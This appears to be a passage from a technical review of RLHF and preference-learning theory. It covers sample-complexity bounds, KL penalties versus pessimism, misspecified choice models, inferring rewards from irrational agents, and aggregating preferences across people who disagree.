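Comparing answers against a closely matched opponent reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the opponent is a weak starting model. An answer from the current policy whose reward is 5 higher than the weak model's wins 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is 6 higher wins 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. Against an opponent whose reward is also 5 higher than the weak model's, the same two answers would win 50% and 73% of the time.

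Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore works in rounds. In each round, the policy learns to beat a fixed opponent. It gets a bonus for trying policies that might have a high win rate. The new policy then becomes the next round's opponent. Even a poor opponent is useful at first, because a policy that beats it much more than half the time must be better by at least a constant amount. After about R rounds, where R is the largest reward difference, the opponent is good enough for win rates to be informative about rewards.

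The number of samples needed grows as dR⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, which is worse than the 22,600 in the earlier table, but for R = 10 it is 10 million, compared with 485 million in the table. The comparison is rough because the constants are unknown. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that win probabilities are linear in known features of the two answers, and that the starting model gives the best answers a reasonable probability.

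Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human judges. On held-out prompts, the simplified version had a win rate of 73.3%, against 72.4% for a standard iterative form of DPO. The gain is small, but another of their experiments supports the explanation. When one answer in each pair always came from the starting model, the distribution of rewards barely improved between the second and third rounds of training.

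### Whether a penalty can replace pessimism

For a neural network, nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model may serve as a substitute, because a policy that stays close to that model mostly gives answers of the kind that people compared. More recent work analyses the penalty directly. The developer maximises

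expected reward − (1/η) · KL(policy, reference).

The reference is the starting model, and the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, taken over the policy's answers. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective changes smoothly with the reward, so a small reward error e causes a loss of only about e², whereas a greedy policy can lose e. Halving the loss then takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much.

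*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this faster rate for a pessimistic method when the data cover the best penalised policy. It also shows that certain other penalties make both pessimism and the coverage condition unnecessary. For the KL penalty, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) establishes the fast rate without pessimism. However, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), plain estimates achieve the fast rate only if the data cover all policies or the bound includes a factor exponential in η. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) similarly shows that, in tasks with many steps, adding pessimism removes an exponential dependence on η and on the number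 of steps. A penalty can therefore be relied on to replace pessimism only if it is strong.

The more serious problem is that the fast rate applies only to reward minus penalty. Zhao and colleagues note that for reward alone, the number of samples still grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Their analysis also assumes that the reference policy generated the data. In the four-action example, that reference policy would almost always choose a1 or a2 and never choose a4. The best penalised policy would then earn about −0.95, and its loss under the guarantee would be zero, even though a4 earns 0.1.

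Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the fast rate to comparisons collected during training and to a broad family of penalties. After T rounds, the loss on the penalised objective is of order 1/T. The constant in the bound is smaller for a mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties than for KL alone, and simulations with 25 features and ten answers were consistent with this. But they assume a finite list of candidate rewards that includes the true one, with all rewards between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference in reward is then 1, which makes 1/γ² only about 26, so their analysis doesn't address the problem of a wide reward range.

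### Beyond linear rewards and perfect training

Zhu and colleagues also have a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it includes an error term that doesn't vanish however many comparisons there are. The bound in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does go to zero, shrinking as n to the power −β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)). Here d is now the number of inputs to the network, β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly people prefer the best answer.

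With ten inputs and β = 2, halving the bound takes about 2 million times as much data if α is 0, and 128 times as much if α is close to 1. With thousands of inputs, the bound is useless for any realistic dataset. Clear preferences help here because a policy can then pick the right answer despite larger errors in the reward. This is consistent with the exponential factor, which concerns how well the data determine the size of the reward differences. Luo and colleagues treat the reward range as a fixed constant.

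When people judge whole trajectories, learning may be statistically intractable if a trajectory's quality is a nonlinear function of its steps, according to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

All the fixed-dataset bounds above assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* and analyse the training itself. They show that the loss falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, if the features seen in training come close to spanning those of all possible answers. This rate does not explicitly depend on d. Gradient ascent needs about n² steps to reach it, and the stochastic version, which uses less computation per step, needs about n⁴. For 1,000 prompts, that is about a million steps for gradient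 ascent and a trillion for the stochastic version.

However, Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every answer to the training prompts. This assumption suits mathematics problems with an automatic checker better than it suits human comparisons. Their result covers how well a policy generalises to new prompts, but not the error from learning the reward. They also assume a linear reward, and they warn that if the model is misspecified, people who rely on such guarantees in safety-critical uses could underestimate alignment errors.

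## Checking that people's choices fit the assumed model

The bounds on comparisons all assume that some candidate reward function, combined with the assumed model of choice, produces the choices people make. If none does, the model is misspecified. The estimate still converges as data accumulate, but it converges to a wrong reward.

The judge described earlier picks the worse state in 10% of comparisons, however large the gap. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 0.9, 0). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% win rate means a reward difference of 2.2. But if state 1 beats state 2 by 2.2 and state 2 beats state 3 by 2.2, state 1 should win 98.8% of its comparisons with state 3. It wins 90%, so no rewards fit all three pairs. If the judge compares each pair equally often, the maximum likelihood estimate tends to (1.63, 0, −1.63), which puts state 2 halfway between the others instead of nine-tenths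 of the way up. Collecting a million comparisons would make the error bars tiny but would not correct this error.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case. Comparison data determine how often each answer wins against each answer it was compared with. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit converges to the rewards whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, on average over the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues' bound shrinks around this closest fit for much the same reason that it shrinks around the true reward when the model is right. The set of plausible rewards used for pessimism shrinks with it and may eventually exclude the true reward.

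Developers can make the Bradley–Terry model hold by design, for example by drawing the "good" answer in each pair from one generator and the "bad" answer independently from another. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first generator's probability of producing an answer to the second's, so it reflects what people want only to the extent that the generators do.

### Irrationality of an unknown kind

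What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents how well they pursue it by a "planner", a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all of a person's biases. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly, and examines which pairs of planner and reward would produce that policy.

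Consider the resident who turns the heater on below 70 degrees and off otherwise. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The resident likes 70 degrees and plans rationally.
- The resident hates 70 degrees and is anti-rational, always choosing the action that is worst by their own standards.
- The resident doesn't care about the temperature and works the switch out of habit.

Any policy can be explained by several pairs of planner and reward. If R is 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for all others, a planner that maximises immediate reward produces the policy from R, and a planner that minimises it produces the same policy from −R. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy is consistent with any reward, including zero.

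Watching an optimal expert in several environments narrows down the reward, but it can't distinguish a rational resident with reward R from an anti-rational one with reward −R, because the two would behave identically in every house.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits determines the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The artificial pairs above need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which of the resident's habits are mistakes and which reflect preferences. Simplicity can't rule out the opposite reward either, because reversing the signs of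 a sensible planner and its reward adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language.

They propose adding "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward that cannot be deduced from behaviour. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An engineer might assume, for example, that a shivering resident wants to be warmer. Another example is the standard assumption that experts are noisily rational, which rules out the anti-rational explanation without testing it.

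### How accurate the assumptions must be

No simple model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how a demonstrator can depart from each standard model without making the inferred reward faulty.

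Assuming the wrong noise level is often harmless. If people are half as noisy as the observer assumes, the observer will estimate every reward difference to be twice its true size, but the same plans remain best.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can make an observer infer the reverse of a person's preference. Suppose someone values chocolate at 1 and cake at 2 and discounts by 0.5 per step, while the observer assumes 0.9. The observer correctly infers the value of chocolate from choices between chocolate now and nothing. When the person chooses between chocolate now, worth 1, and cake in two steps, worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, they take the chocolate 62% of the time. From this the observer correctly infers that the delayed cake is worth 0.5, but divides by 0.9² = 0.81 instead of 0.5² = 0.25 and concludes that cake is worth 0.62. A robot with this reward would serve chocolate when both are available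 immediately, although the person prefers cake. Skalse and Abate note that people seem to discount hyperbolically, in which case no single discount factor is right.

Wrong transition probabilities can be just as damaging. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, a tiny error in one probability moved the whole feasible reward set.

If people's choices don't fit the assumed model, the remedy is a more accurate model of behaviour, and there is some evidence that this works. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the behavioural model from data, but had significant practical difficulties.

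### One reward for people who disagree

Even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a mixed population generally does not. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by a reward difference of 2 and 40% prefer answer B by 4.

| Group | Share | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Minority | 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 53.6% |

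A developer who pools the comparisons sees A win 53.6% of the time and fits a reward difference of ln(0.536/0.464), or +0.14. The true average difference is −0.4, so the fitted reward favours the wrong answer. After 50 comparisons, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.70, which just includes the true average. After 1,000 comparisons it runs from 0.02 to 0.27, and after 100,000 it runs from 0.13 to 0.16.

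The minority's preference is twice as strong as the majority's, but this has little effect on the votes. Doubling a difference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the preferred answer only from 88% to 98%.

No other way of analysing the same votes can fix this. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 would also choose A 53.6% of the time, and a method that uses only anonymous votes cannot tell the two populations apart. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, for any method, the error in the average reward can be arbitrarily large, even with two people, two answers and perfectly representative data. For instance, if A wins 50.5% of the time, one person may prefer A by 0.04 while the other is indifferent, for an average of 0.02. Or one may prefer A by 20 while the other prefers B by 4.6, for an average of 7.7. Raising the 20 to 1,000 would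 greatly increase the average but hardly change the votes.

The average of −0.4 is also correct only if a unit of reward means the same for everyone. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows the noise to vary between prompts and points out that binary choices determine only the reward difference divided by the noise. The same algebra applies if the noise varies between people. Members of the minority might prefer B by only 2 but choose with half the noise. They would vote exactly as before, so choices alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the average would now be +0.4 and A would be the better answer.

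### What the pooled fit rewards

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others, provided people compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for any "hidden context" that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, most customers of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer not to see information about grants for poorer students. RLHF then teaches the chatbot to omit this information, which benefits the majority little and greatly harms the students who need it. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

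An answer's Borda count depends on the other answers it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people and three answers.

| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

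If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the data, and the other two share the rest equally, the fit ranks the second answer above the first, as the average does. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the fit ranks the first above the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The problem remains with unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues find similar effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimate rewards for three political groups. Borda count ranks the third of the four options highest, although no group likes it best, while "not at all likely" has the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each option appears also changes the Borda winner.

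Procaccia and colleagues show that adding near-copies of an answer can significantly change the reward that standard RLHF learns. This can happen by accident, because chatbots often produce several versions of the same answer. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that near-copies then make little difference. But no reweighting of anonymous votes recovers the average reward.

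Pooled votes can form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. No reward can reproduce this, because the three reward differences must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model with richer features may expose more such conflicts, because it distinguishes answers that a cruder model would score alike. In the paper's experiments, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

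### Collecting more than anonymous votes

A developer first needs to know whether people disagree at all. An even split between A and B can come from random answers or from half the people firmly preferring each option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that people have no preference but the form forces them to choose.

Asking the same people twice reveals lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain reveals forced choices. In the 60/40 example, two different people disagree 49.7% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 14% of the time. If everyone preferred A by 0.14, both figures would be 49.7%. Repeating a question works only if people answer afresh instead of remembering what they said. To classify one question with 95% confidence when the measures lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds, the guarantee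 requires about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the option to abstain.

Another remedy is to offer three answers at a time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half −β. Every two-way comparison comes out at 50%, as if everyone were indifferent. Now suppose people choose among a long, a medium and a short answer. Half of them prefer long to medium by 2 and medium to short by 2, and the other half have the reverse preferences. They choose the medium answer 12% of the time, whereas indifferent people would choose it 33% of the time.

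Three-way choices can identify the whole distribution of weights in the population, even if each person chooses only once. This requires a linear reward, features that vary widely enough, and answers shown to people that are unrelated to their preferences. The result also assumes that everyone has the same noise level, so the problem of comparing rewards between people remains.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. For the opposite types, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, against 52% and 55% for models trained on two-way choices. For the third type, the models trained on three-way choices did slightly worse. Models given each person's type reached 71% to 77%, so most of the possible gain was still missing.

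Developers can also record who gave each answer. They can then estimate a person's weights separately if that person gives enough varied comparisons, which means at least as many as there are features, or 4,096 for the LLaMA model. Shirali and colleagues show that even two answers from each person allow an approximate correction to DPO. For an exact result, their method needs an answer from every type of person on every comparison, and it learns only from comparisons where all types agree. They prove that no DPO-style objective that converges to the right policy can use comparisons where types disagree. In the 60/40 example, one member from each group would agree only 13% of the time. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding these comparisons but takes more computing and storage.

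### People who judge decisions instead of rewards

The standard model assumes that people compare clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each one, which gives its partial return. People may instead judge by regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 at its destination. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins. In another, it makes three moves straight towards the destination. The first clip has the higher partial return, −1 against −3, but the second shows better driving. If people prefer the second clip, a method that assumes they choose by partial return must give coins a negative reward to fit that preference.

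Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people's choices can be made to fit the assumed model more closely. They taught volunteers the scoring rules of a driving game, so that the true reward was known, and randomly assigned them to an intervention or a control group. Most volunteers then compared about 50 pairs of clips. The researchers measured how well the target model predicted these choices and how often a reward learned from the choices led to near-optimal driving.

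| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Choices closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the partial return or regret of each clip | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training people to use the model | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
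| Training in one game, testing in another | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't an option in practice. Training people is feasible, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game exhausted the volunteers. In that second game, regret fitted untrained people's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained to use it. This suggests that it may be easier to make the algorithm assume regret than to change how people choose, although regret is harder to compute.

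Rewording the question people are asked takes almost no effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleportation, rewording had no significant effect in the intended direction. One question, meant to get people to consider both the rewards in a clip and where the van ended up, significantly shifted their choices towards regret instead.

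In the third row of the table, people followed the assumed model more closely, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which partial returns did not distinguish the true reward well enough from other rewards.

Partial return and regret differ little when a chatbot gives a single answer, because there is only one decision to judge. The difference matters when people compare whole conversations or long tasks.
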